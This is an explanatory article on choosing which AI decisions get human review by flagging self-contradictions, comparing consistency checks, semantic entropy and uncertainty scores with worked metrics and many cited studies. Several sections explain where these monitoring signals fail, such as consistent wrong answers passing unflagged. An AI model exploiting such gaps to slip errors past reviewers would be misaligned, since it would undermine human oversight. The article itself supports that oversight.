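# Using detected self-contradictions to decide which AI decisions get human review

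## Why must someone choose which AI decisions a person checks?

In human review of AI decisions, a person looks at what an automated system has produced, such as a ruling on an insurance claim, a translation or a change to a program, and corrects it if it is wrong. But the systems work far faster than people can read. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, assume that experts cannot feasibly review every decision of a widely used system. Someone therefore has to choose which decisions people check. One proposal is to check those on which the system contradicts itself, because when two of its outputs cannot both be right, at least one is wrong.

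The review budget is the number of decisions that people can check in a given period. A triage signal is any score or flag that helps to choose those decisions.

### Where the shortage comes from

Software companies face this shortage. A colleague normally reviews a developer's change to a program before it joins the shared code, and AI tools now write many of these changes. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and collected 2,590 survey responses there. Among developers who remembered reviewing before AI-written code arrived, 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Thirty-five percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One interviewee said that hurried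 colleagues wanted an approval rather than a review.

These are self-reports from a single firm, but data on software releases support the same conclusion. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find that human bottlenecks later in production reduce the gains from AI coding tools. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means the two substitute poorly for each other, so more AI output yields little unless people's work also increases.

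Reviewers used to decide informally how closely to check a change based on who wrote it, giving a newcomer's work more time than a trusted colleague's. One developer told Newman and colleagues that this no longer works because nobody knows how closely an author has read what the AI wrote, so every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. Using AI for review didn't solve the shortage of reviewer time. Developers who did so reported slightly more trouble with review volume than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded people are the most likely to try it. If a team doesn't choose what to check and spreads the same hours over everything, all of its checks will be shallow.

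### What the review is for

People review decisions to catch errors before they do harm, to measure how often the AI is wrong, or to gather labels that will improve it. A set of cases that suits one of these aims can be nearly useless for another.

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme, uses separate methods to catch improper payments and to measure them. Its payment software mostly applies fixed rules, although a pilot that brings AI into the approval of some treatments began in 2026, but it faces the same problem of scale. Contractors processed more than 1.1 billion claims in fiscal year 2023 and must by law pay a claim with no visible defect within 30 days, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a report to Congress by MedPAC, the programme's advisory commission. Staff examine only a small number of claims by hand.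 Medicare hires auditors to catch improper payments by looking where they expect trouble, such as hip braces billed in excessive numbers. A separate programme measures improper payments by drawing a random sample, which in 2025 was about 37,500 claims, or roughly one in 30,000. From that sample, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, estimates in *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* that improper payments made up 6.55% of the total for fiscal 2025, or $28.83 billion.

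The auditors' own results could not have supplied that figure, because they look where errors are common, and the error rate they find describes their targets rather than the whole programme. The random sample can, however, inform targeted review. CMS's *Medical Review and Education* includes the sample's findings among the grounds on which contractors pick claims for it.

Choosing which decisions to review is different when the goal is to gather labels, the correct answers that reviewers attach to cases and that developers can use to retrain a system. Active learning studies which examples people should label so that a model learns more from fewer labels. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from review that keeps wrong answers away from users. Suppose a system makes the same mistake on 100 nearly identical claims. A reviewer who wants to prevent harm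 should catch all 100, because each correction spares someone a wrong decision. A reviewer who wants to improve the system learns little from the tenth after seeing the first nine, and would do better to check an unfamiliar kind of case, even one that the system probably got right.

Reviewing self-contradictions is in the first place a proposal for catching errors, and it has three rivals:

- A self-contradiction is two or more outputs of one system that cannot all be right, as when it approves a claim on one run and refuses the same claim on the next.
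- An uncertainty estimate is a number, taken from a model or trained on its internals, for how likely its answer is to be wrong.
- Cross-model disagreement is a difference between the answers or probabilities of two or more separate models.
- Random choice ignores the content of the decisions and gives each the same chance of review.

### Measuring what a signal finds

A hypothetical system makes 10,000 decisions in a month, 500 of them wrong, and staff have time to review 400 of the decisions. The base rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong, is 5%.

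Suppose the staff pick their 400 decisions by lottery. On average, 20 of them (5%) will be wrong, though the count will usually fall between 12 and 28. Precision is the share of flagged decisions that are wrong, so if we treat the 400 drawn as flagged, the lottery's precision is 5%. The capture rate is the share of all wrong decisions that get reviewed, which here is 20 out of 500, or 4%. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, so a lottery's lift is 1. The other 480 errors are among the 9,600 decisions that nobody checks, so 5% of those are still wrong.

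Lift also equals the capture rate divided by the share of decisions reviewed, so it can be used to compare studies with different review budgets. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three language models translate 15,493 passages of Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon, and tested five signals on a sample of 3,000 translations. The best signal was a quality score from a panel of stronger models. The 10% of translations it ranked as riskiest contained 81.6% of the major errors, a lift of about 8. Language models also labeled the errors in that sample, which might favor a score from other language models, but the score was still the best of the five on 500 cases that Metzger judged himself.

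A lift measured at one review budget may not hold at another. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewers who checked the 5% of hiring decisions with the highest bias scores would have found 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, a lift of 11. The top 1% would have given them half of the harmed candidates, so the next 4% added only about five percentage points, hardly more than a random 4% of all decisions would have found. The paper describes the remaining decisions as a long tail that needs no review, which is hard to reconcile with the 45% of harmed candidates among them.

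The review budget also limits how many errors a signal can catch. With 400 reviews, even a perfect signal catches only 400 of the 500 errors, for a capture rate of 80% and a lift of 20. The same limit applied to Park and colleagues' test set of 720 answers, half of them wrong. Reviewing a random 20% left 80% of the wrong answers unread, and even a perfect ranking would have left 60%, because 144 reviews cannot cover 360 errors. Gibbs and colleagues instead fix the share of errors that may escape and look for the fewest reviews that achieve it. If the staff in the invented example could let no more than 10% of errors escape, they would need at least 450 reviews, however good their signal was.

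A signal can fail by sending correct decisions to human review or by letting wrong ones through. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) calls the first failure "audit cost" and the second "audit risk". An organisation that can choose how many decisions to review has to trade one failure off against the other. Fixing the number of reviews at 400 removes the trade-off, because each extra error among the 400 raises both precision and the capture rate.

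Precision is easier to measure than the capture rate. Staff can calculate precision from the reviews they have done. For the capture rate they also need the total number of errors, and as Gibbs and colleagues stress, an error is discovered only if someone audits the decision. The invented example assumes a total of 500, but in practice staff have to estimate it by reviewing some decisions at random. If they instead took the error rate from 400 highly suspect decisions, half of them wrong, they would conclude that the system fails 50% of the time when it actually fails 5% of the time.

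### Why a high AUROC can go with a poor capture rate

Research on triage signals often reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong decision as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out that this meaning stays the same however rare the errors are. That makes AUROC convenient for comparing signals across datasets, but a poor guide to how many of the decisions a reviewer checks will be wrong.

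*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, works through the consequence for precision. At an AUROC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of "high-risk" flags are correct if half of all defendants go on to the predicted outcome. If 10% do, about 25% of flags are correct, and if 3% do, about 10%. The tool has not become worse at sorting people (its lift in fact rises, from 1.4 to about 3.3). There are simply more harmless cases for it to flag by mistake. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

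precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the base rate (the share of decisions that are wrong), TPR is the share of wrong decisions that the signal flags, and FPR is the share of right decisions that it flags. For example, a signal might flag 40% of wrong decisions and 2% of right ones. If 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, it flags 200 errors and raises 190 false alarms, so its precision is 51%. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 20 errors and raises 199 false alarms, so its precision is 9%, although its AUROC is the same.

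The capture rate also depends on where the errors fall in the ranking. An AUROC of 0.90 means that, on average, a wrong decision has 10% of the right decisions ahead of it in the queue. When errors are rare, right decisions make up nearly the whole queue. Here, 10% of the 9,500 right decisions is 950, more than twice the number of decisions the staff can review. How many errors they catch therefore depends on how the errors are spread around that average, which AUROC does not measure. Every row of this table except the first describes a signal with an AUROC of 0.90.

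| How the signal orders the 10,000 decisions | AUROC | Errors among 400 reviews | Precision | Capture rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.50 | 20 | 5% | 4% | 1 |
| 950 right decisions, then all 500 wrong ones, then the rest | 0.90 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Scores of right and wrong decisions form two bell curves of equal width | 0.90 | 205 | 51% | 41% | 10 |
| 400 wrong decisions, then the other 100 scattered evenly among the right ones | 0.90 | 400 | 100% | 80% | 20 |

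The second and fourth rows are extremes, and most real signals will fall between them. Still, a signal with an AUROC of 0.90 can do worse than random selection on this budget.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove an identity that accounts for the gap. Average the capture rate over every possible budget, from no reviews to a review of everything, and the result is

p/2 + (1 − p) × AUROC

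For the invented system and an AUROC of 0.90, that average is 88%. Budgets of 400 or fewer reviews make up only 4% of the range, so a signal can fail at all of them and barely lower its score. Most of the 88% comes from budgets of several thousand reviews, which is more than anyone can do.

The same thing happens with real models. Gulati and Wunder had Gemma 3, an open model from Google, solve 1,319 school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers. It got 6.1% of them wrong, or about 80. The probability it gave to a "yes, correct" verdict had an AUROC of 0.848. Reviewing the 66 answers (5%) with the lowest probability would have caught about 21 of the errors, or 26%. That is about five times as many as a random sample of the same size would catch, but it leaves about 59 wrong answers unreviewed. A second score, which the researchers trained on the model's internal activity while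 it judged, had an only slightly higher AUROC, 0.879, but caught 49% of the errors in a review of the same size.

With Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, the trained score had a slightly lower AUROC than the model's own verdict (0.858 against 0.873), a difference small enough to be chance. But with 5% of decisions reviewed, the trained score caught 40% of the errors and the model's own verdict caught 31%. By 20%, the researchers could no longer tell the two scores apart. Perhaps one transaction in 1,000 involves money laundering, so *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) treats AUROC as unreliable for running an alert desk. One of its measures is the share of laundering in the top part of the queue, where analysts start work.

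## How is a self-contradiction found, and what does it prove?

A person can sometimes show that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, nobody knows yet whether women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035. But the probability that they will and the probability that they won't must add up to 100%, so a model that puts both at 70% has made a mistake. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this reasoning into a general test for decisions that people cannot check directly.

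A tester first picks inputs x₁, x₂, … that stand in some relation P, such as one question being the opposite of the other. Whenever P holds, the true answers y₁, y₂, … must stand in a matching relation Q. In the Senate example, Q is that the two probabilities sum to one:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

The tester then runs the model on the inputs. If the outputs break Q, at least one of them is wrong. The tester needs to know that P holds and that Q follows from it, but doesn't need to know any of the true answers. Software engineers test programs in much the same way and call it metamorphic testing.

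A breach of a hard rule proves an error because the rule has no exceptions, while a breach of a soft rule, which holds most of the time, is only a reason for suspicion. Fluri and colleagues mostly used hard rules, accepting that they would find fewer errors. Whether a rule is hard can depend on how the tester words the question. In a test on bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues used the rule that a worse criminal record should never help a defendant. Earlier studies had asked whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. With that question the rule might be soft, because beyond some point another crime on the record might conceivably lower the true chance of reoffending. They therefore asked whether the defendant should be released.

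### Five checks and a worked violation

Fluri and colleagues ran five kinds of check on language models.

| Check | Example | What the true answers must obey | Size of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | One question about banana exports in four wordings | All four probabilities are equal | Highest minus lowest |
| Negation | Will over half of US senators be women in 2035? Will half or fewer? | The two probabilities sum to 1 | Distance of the sum from 1 |
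| Monotonicity | The men's 100-metre record by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 | The time never gets slower | (1 − ρ) / 2 |
| Bayes' rule | Winning the US presidency (A) and winning the popular vote (B) | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B) | Square root of the gap between the two sides |
| Worsened criminal record | Bail for a defendant, then for the same defendant with an extra crime | The second decision is no more lenient | Broken or not |

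Violations of Bayes' rule are the least obvious of these. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning the presidency and a 40% chance of winning the popular vote. It also gives the party an 80% chance of winning the popular vote if it wins the presidency, and a 60% chance of winning the presidency if it wins the popular vote. Each figure looks reasonable on its own, but together they give two different answers for the chance that the party wins both: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Fluri and colleagues measure the violation as the square root of the gap, which is √0.16 = 0.4 here, and call any violation above 0.2 strong.

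A threshold like this can hide real errors. In the monotonicity check, ρ is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the forecasts run in the required order and −1 when they run in reverse. Suppose a model forecasts record times of 9.58, 9.55, 9.56, 9.52 and 9.50 seconds for the five dates. The third forecast contradicts the second, because a record time can't rise, yet ρ is 0.9 and the violation is only 0.05. Some tolerance is still needed for probabilities, because the models that Fluri and colleagues tested tended to answer in multiples of 5%, and rounding alone can make a sum wrong by 0.05.

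### The 2023 experiments

The first test subject was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). When a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring it cannot change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such boards and compared Leela's rating of each with its ratings of seven rotations and reflections. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the boards, but by more than 0.5 for only 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after the move Leela recommended. Giving the program eight times as much search cut such failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

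Language models contradicted themselves much more often. The researchers wrote 380 forecasting problems in 1,220 versions, asked two OpenAI models each version three times, and took the median answer. The table shows the share of problems with a strong violation.

| Check | Problems | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
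| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Little of this is due to chance. When the researchers repeated a question word for word instead of paraphrasing it, GPT-3.5-turbo's rate of strong violations fell from about 30% to 6%.

They also told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and make its two answers consistent. Its negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and it did no better on Bayes' rule. Training can also reduce one kind of inconsistency while increasing another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to forecast better. Measured by what a trader could earn from the inconsistent forecasts, its paraphrase violations fell by a third and its negation violations rose by 46%. A model that passes the checks its developer trained it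 on may therefore still fail others.

The bail test used the records of 1,560 real defendants. For each one, the researchers made ten altered copies, five with a worse record and five with a better one, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), at least one alteration moved the answer the wrong way. The model could also answer "undecided", and it switched between yes and no in only ten of the 78 cases. Fluri and colleagues suspect that the rate was low because each case consisted of a handful of facts, to which a model can easily apply a simple rule. A model can apply such a rule consistently even if the rule is legally unsound.

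The choice of probe also affects whether a contradiction is found. In another legal test, a classifier predicted whether 500 cases involved a human rights violation. When the researchers paraphrased a random fact in a case, the prediction flipped only if it was already close to 50%. When they paraphrased the fact to which the classifier gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

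### Rates on newer models

Models released in 2026 rarely break some consistency rules but still break others often. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on one rule of each kind. In English, neither model rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, though Sonnet did so 5% of the time in Japanese. But on English dose-response questions, where the probability should move in one direction as some quantity grows, Opus got the order backwards 29% of the time and Sonnet 33%. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that models often failed on negation and that larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones.

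The rate also depends on how the tester reads the answer. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) took 160 texts that each fit exactly one of three labels, and asked models separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. Judged by the probability it put on "yes" as its next word, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs and "yes" to both in 4. When the same model wrote out its probabilities, it favored the same answer to both questions in only 57 pairs. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, did so in 32. The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from one by 0.064 on average, about five times what its random variation would produce.

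In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions with and without a "not", such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The same answer cannot be right for both. When the question was negated, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40%.

### Asking the same question again

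Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If it says an insurance policy ends in March on one run and in April on another, at least one answer is wrong. This resampling disagreement fits the same framework, where P is that the questions are identical and Q is that their true answers are identical.

Counting such disagreements is harder than it sounds, because two answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Their method has three steps:

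1. Put the question to the model several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model judges this.
3. Treat each group's share of the samples as its probability, p, and compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, adding up over the groups.

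The third step describes the discrete version. The standard version weights the groups by the probabilities the model gave to the words of each answer, but Farquhar and colleagues found that plain counting worked about as well.

Say a model reads a claim file ten times to find when the policy lapsed. Seven answers amount to 1 March, two to 1 April and one to 1 May. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

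H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

For ten answers, entropy ranges from 0, when all have the same meaning, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all have different meanings. Self-consistency, the share of answers that agree with the most common one, is 70% here. If the other three answers gave three different dates, self-consistency would still be 70%, but entropy would rise to 0.94 because it also reflects how much the minority answers differ from each other.

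The grouping step can create false alarms. If three of the seven March answers say "March" without the day, and the second model puts them in a separate group, the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.28, although none of the seven contradicts another. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case. When they asked when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and another gave only the year, so the method treated the model as uncertain. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), automatic grouping of this kind agreed with a human rater on roughly 80% to 89% of pairs of answers.

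Different answers across runs show an error only when the question has a single right answer. A model that has to give a reason for refusing an insurance claim, for example, can truthfully name a lapsed policy on one run and a missing signature on the next.

### Contradictions inside one answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, a single response can be enough to find a self-contradiction. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines a response as inconsistent if parts of it are incompatible, or if its conclusion conflicts with its own premises, calculations or steps. A factual error alone doesn't count.

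A simple program can find some of these conflicts if the reasoning has a fixed format. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write its steps in a form that resembles code. They tested it on medical scores that doctors work out by applying a list of rules. A program then compared the number of rules the model had listed with the number it had applied. The numbers differed in 14% of cases, and the model's final answer was right in 21% of those, compared with 47% of the cases where the numbers matched.

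A contradiction can also be harmless. On a second set of tasks, in which the model filled in a formula, its written arithmetic was wrong in 49% of cases. Yet it reached the right answer about as often with faulty arithmetic (84%) as with correct arithmetic (83%). So many of these errors made no difference probably because the benchmark accepts answers that are close enough, while the program checked for exact equality.

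Ordinary prose is harder to check for contradictions. In *LogicTrack* (2026), formal logic solvers audit a model's reasoning, but a language model still has to judge whether an assumption conflicts with the context. Language models can be bad at this. One test in the benchmark from *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) measures whether a model notices a contradiction in a chain of reasoning, and five small open models tuned to follow instructions all scored zero on it.

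Stronger models miss contradictions too. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) built 60 test transcripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for mismatches. Many of the transcripts had a planted mismatch, either between the reasoning and the answer or within the reasoning. Opus found most of the cases in which the answer contradicted the reasoning, but identified none of the five in which the reasoning argued for incompatible conclusions.

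Santano then ran the same scan on transcripts from three other models and found inconsistency rates between 0% and 26%, depending on the model and the task. The 26% came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions. Google provides only a summary of that model's reasoning, so some of those inconsistencies may be between the answer and the summary rather than the model's full reasoning.

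### What a contradiction leaves open

Suppose a system answers yes both to "Should we pay this claim?" and to "Should we refuse this claim?" One of the answers is wrong, and the contradiction doesn't show which. But the insurer acts only on the first answer. If the second answer is the wrong one, a reviewer who opens the file will find a correct decision and will have used one of the month's 400 reviews.

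Errors are likely to be common in the second answer, because the tester's extra question is often the harder one. Fluri and colleagues traced many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst negation failures to its missing the word "not" or otherwise answering the opposite question. Yoon and colleagues counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so every contradiction in their figures came from a wrong answer to the negated question. GPT-5.6 Luna contradicted itself on 52% of those questions. If the invented system did the same on its 9,500 right decisions, it would raise 4,940 false alarms. Even if it also contradicted itself on all 500 wrong decisions, the precision would be only 9%. Yoon and colleagues also found, across six open models, that the more confident a model had been in its first answer, the more likely it was to repeat that answer to the negated question. A negation check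 of this kind could therefore send reviewers to the decisions that least need review.

Real systems may do much better than this, since "Should we refuse this claim?" is a more natural question than "What is not the capital of Spain?" But before an organisation relies on its checks, it has to measure how often they fail on correct decisions.

In the bail test, a model that refuses bail to the real defendant but would grant it to an invented one with a worse record has made at least one mistake, though it may have judged the real defendant correctly. At least three of the ten readings of the claim file were wrong, because no more than seven agreed. Those seven may be right, and the system may have issued one of them, but all ten may also be wrong.

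A contradiction proves nothing if the rule behind it doesn't hold, and a common reason is that a paraphrase changes the question's meaning. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write their paraphrases and checked them by hand, but they acknowledge that they may have missed some faulty ones. One published example asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050. A paraphrase of it asks about at least 100 casualties, a word that usually includes the wounded. A forecaster should give the second question a higher probability, but the check would count that as a violation.

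One safeguard is to have a second model confirm that the two wordings mean the same thing. Another is to keep the question as it is and add fixed, neutral phrases around it, so that no model has to rewrite it. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) describes a test that used both methods, in which models had to say whether software could check a requirement or whether it needed judgment. OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly changed its answers under paraphrase because it gave nearly the same answer to everything, but it was the least stable of all the models under the fixed phrases.

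Passing a consistency check is weak evidence that a model is right. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, point out that a model which answers 0.5 to every question satisfies the negation rule but gives the user no information. A model can also repeat the same wrong answer every time, and resampling will not reveal the error.

### What the checks cost

Every check except those on a single response requires extra calls to the model. The table shows the number of these calls for the invented system's 10,000 monthly decisions, assuming each new question is asked once.

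| Check | Extra calls per decision | Extra calls per month |
|---|---|---|
| Program that reads structured reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Judge model that reads the reasoning | 1 | 10,000 |
| Negation | 1 | 10,000 |
| Paraphrase, three rewordings | 3 | 30,000 |
| Bayes' rule | 3 | 30,000 |
| Monotonicity, five dates | 4 | 40,000 |
| Worsened or improved record, ten copies | 10 | 100,000 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 10 | 100,000 |

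These are minimums. A paraphrase check also needs calls to write the rewordings and confirm that they keep the meaning. Semantic entropy needs up to 90 further judgments per decision, because a second model may have to compare all 45 pairs of answers in both directions. Asking each question only once also makes the result partly random. Imel and Qi give the example of a model that answers either 0.2 or 0.8 at random, both to a question and to its opposite. Its average answers to the two sum to one, as consistency requires, but the sum of a single pair of answers is off by 0.3 on average. For this reason, Fluri and colleagues asked each forecasting question at least three times. Asking three times in a negation check takes five extra calls instead of one.

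The cost of this depends on the model. Li and colleagues paid under eight cents for 3,360 calls to Jev. At that price, 100,000 calls would cost a little over two dollars. Sending ten related questions in one request did not change how consistent Jev's answers were. Fluri and colleagues spent up to $2,000 on their forecasting and bail experiments in 2023. A system that reads long files and reasons at length before each decision will cost far more per call than a model that returns a single number.

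The money spent on repeated sampling might also buy a better model. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) worked out when sampling a small model repeatedly and passing only the doubtful questions to a large one is cheaper than using the large model for everything. It is cheaper only when an answer from the large model costs more than k / (1 − r) times as much as one from the small model, where k is the number of samples per question and r is the share of questions passed on. With ten samples and 10% of questions passed on, the large model must cost more than 11 times as much per answer.

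*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes how to train a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activity, which takes less computation than drawing ten samples for each new decision. Because the model gives only one answer, the result is an uncertainty estimate rather than a detected contradiction.

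## How many errors do contradictions catch, and which do they miss?

When a system contradicts itself, the wrong answer may not be the decision it issued, so contradictions are worth a reviewer's time only if they often accompany wrong decisions.

### Are inconsistent forecasters less accurate?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on forecasts, which can eventually be checked against what happened. They used ten logical rules. To measure violations of all ten in the same unit, they defined the size of a contradiction as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

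The trader faces a market that offers the model's probabilities as prices. If the trader moves the probability of an event from p to q and the event happens, the trader earns ln(q/p). If it doesn't happen, the trader earns ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Suppose, as in the earlier Senate example, a model gives a 70% chance both to an event and to its opposite. The trader moves both probabilities to 50%. One of the two events must happen, and on that one the trader loses 0.34, because ln(0.5/0.7) = −0.34. On the other the trader earns ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51. The profit is 0.17 either way. If a model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the largest profit that the trader can guarantee is

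V = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

V is zero when a and b sum to one. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a V of about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues count any V at or above that level as a failed check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a sum of 100% by ten points, but their V is 0.057, because a difference of a few points matters more near 0% or 100%.

The researchers ran the checks on forecasters built from eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They compared the size of each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the table, a positive correlation means forecasters with larger violations tended to make larger errors.

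| Rule | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) fits with P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) fits with P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

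The rule about conditional probabilities predicts accuracy well on both sets of questions. The negation and paraphrase checks are the easiest to run, but they predict accuracy poorly on the news questions.

Even the combined figures are only slightly better than those from an ordinary exam. The models' error rates on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that consistency and forecasting accuracy may be linked partly because better models do better at both. The correlations were stronger, at 0.85 and 0.66, for their second measure, which counts how many standard deviations a set of forecasts is from what a consistent but noisy forecaster would produce.

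More consistent models can also make more errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. They also measured how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The models that were more consistent between producing and judging also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for benchmark scores. Ten models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that a buyer can't assume the most consistent model will make the fewest errors.

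### Are the contradictory decisions the wrong ones?

Knowing that less consistent forecasters tend to be less accurate doesn't help a reviewer choose which of a forecaster's answers to check. Suppose one model contradicts itself on 30% of questions and gets 20% wrong, while a second contradicts itself on 15% and gets 10% wrong. The first model is less consistent and less accurate, but its error rate may be the same for its consistent and inconsistent answers. Reviewing its inconsistent answers would then catch no more errors, on average, than reviewing the same number chosen at random.

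*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little we can learn about any one forecast from a contradiction. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, since anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. The obvious compromise is to set both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the compromise makes it worse.

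Evidence on single answers has to come from questions with known answers. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, used 800 questions from two professional finance qualifications and from FinQA, a set of calculations based on financial tables. They put each question to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then asked it again in three altered versions for each of up to ten kinds of alteration, such as paraphrasing it, reordering the options, translating it or adding an irrelevant sentence. A consistency score of 1 means that all the answers agreed, and the researchers counted a score below 0.8 as inconsistent.

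| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 801 | 1,577 | 34% |
| Consistent | 1,213 | 19,579 | 6% |

Contradictions help identify which individual answers are wrong. A reviewer who read only the inconsistent answers would read 10% of the total and find 40% of the errors, 3.9 times as many as in a random sample of the same size. The other 60% are in consistent answers, which look reliable. These percentages are less certain than the sample size suggests, because the 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions and a repeated mistake on one question can count many times.

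Tightening the threshold so that reviewers check every answer with any disagreement would raise the capture rate only from 40% to about 42%. The gain is small partly because of how the score is calculated. With four answers to a multiple-choice question, one differing answer already lowers the score to 0.59, so every threshold between 0.6 and 1 flags the same answers. Zhang and colleagues take the small gain as a sign that the consistent errors are a stable feature of the models, but better evidence of this is that in 78% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to all the altered versions.

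The capture rate also varies with the task. On the easier of two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, 52% of the errors were inconsistent. On FinQA, where the model has to work out a number instead of choosing an option, only 17% were. A model that reads the wrong row of a table will probably read the same row again when someone rewords the question, so its wrong answers may match even though there are far more ways to get a number wrong than to pick a wrong option.

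Systems that carry out tasks in several steps show a similar pattern. Researchers ran such systems repeatedly on the same tasks and counted the different sequences of actions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports accuracy of 82% to 87%, depending on the model, on tasks with at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% on tasks with four or more. Much of this gap reflects task difficulty, since hard tasks produce both more variation and more failures. Among the hard tasks, the models acted consistently in 61 cases, and the automatic scoring marked 52 of those wrong. Roughly 30% of the 52 were correct answers worded differently, so about 36 of the 61 consistent cases were actual failures.

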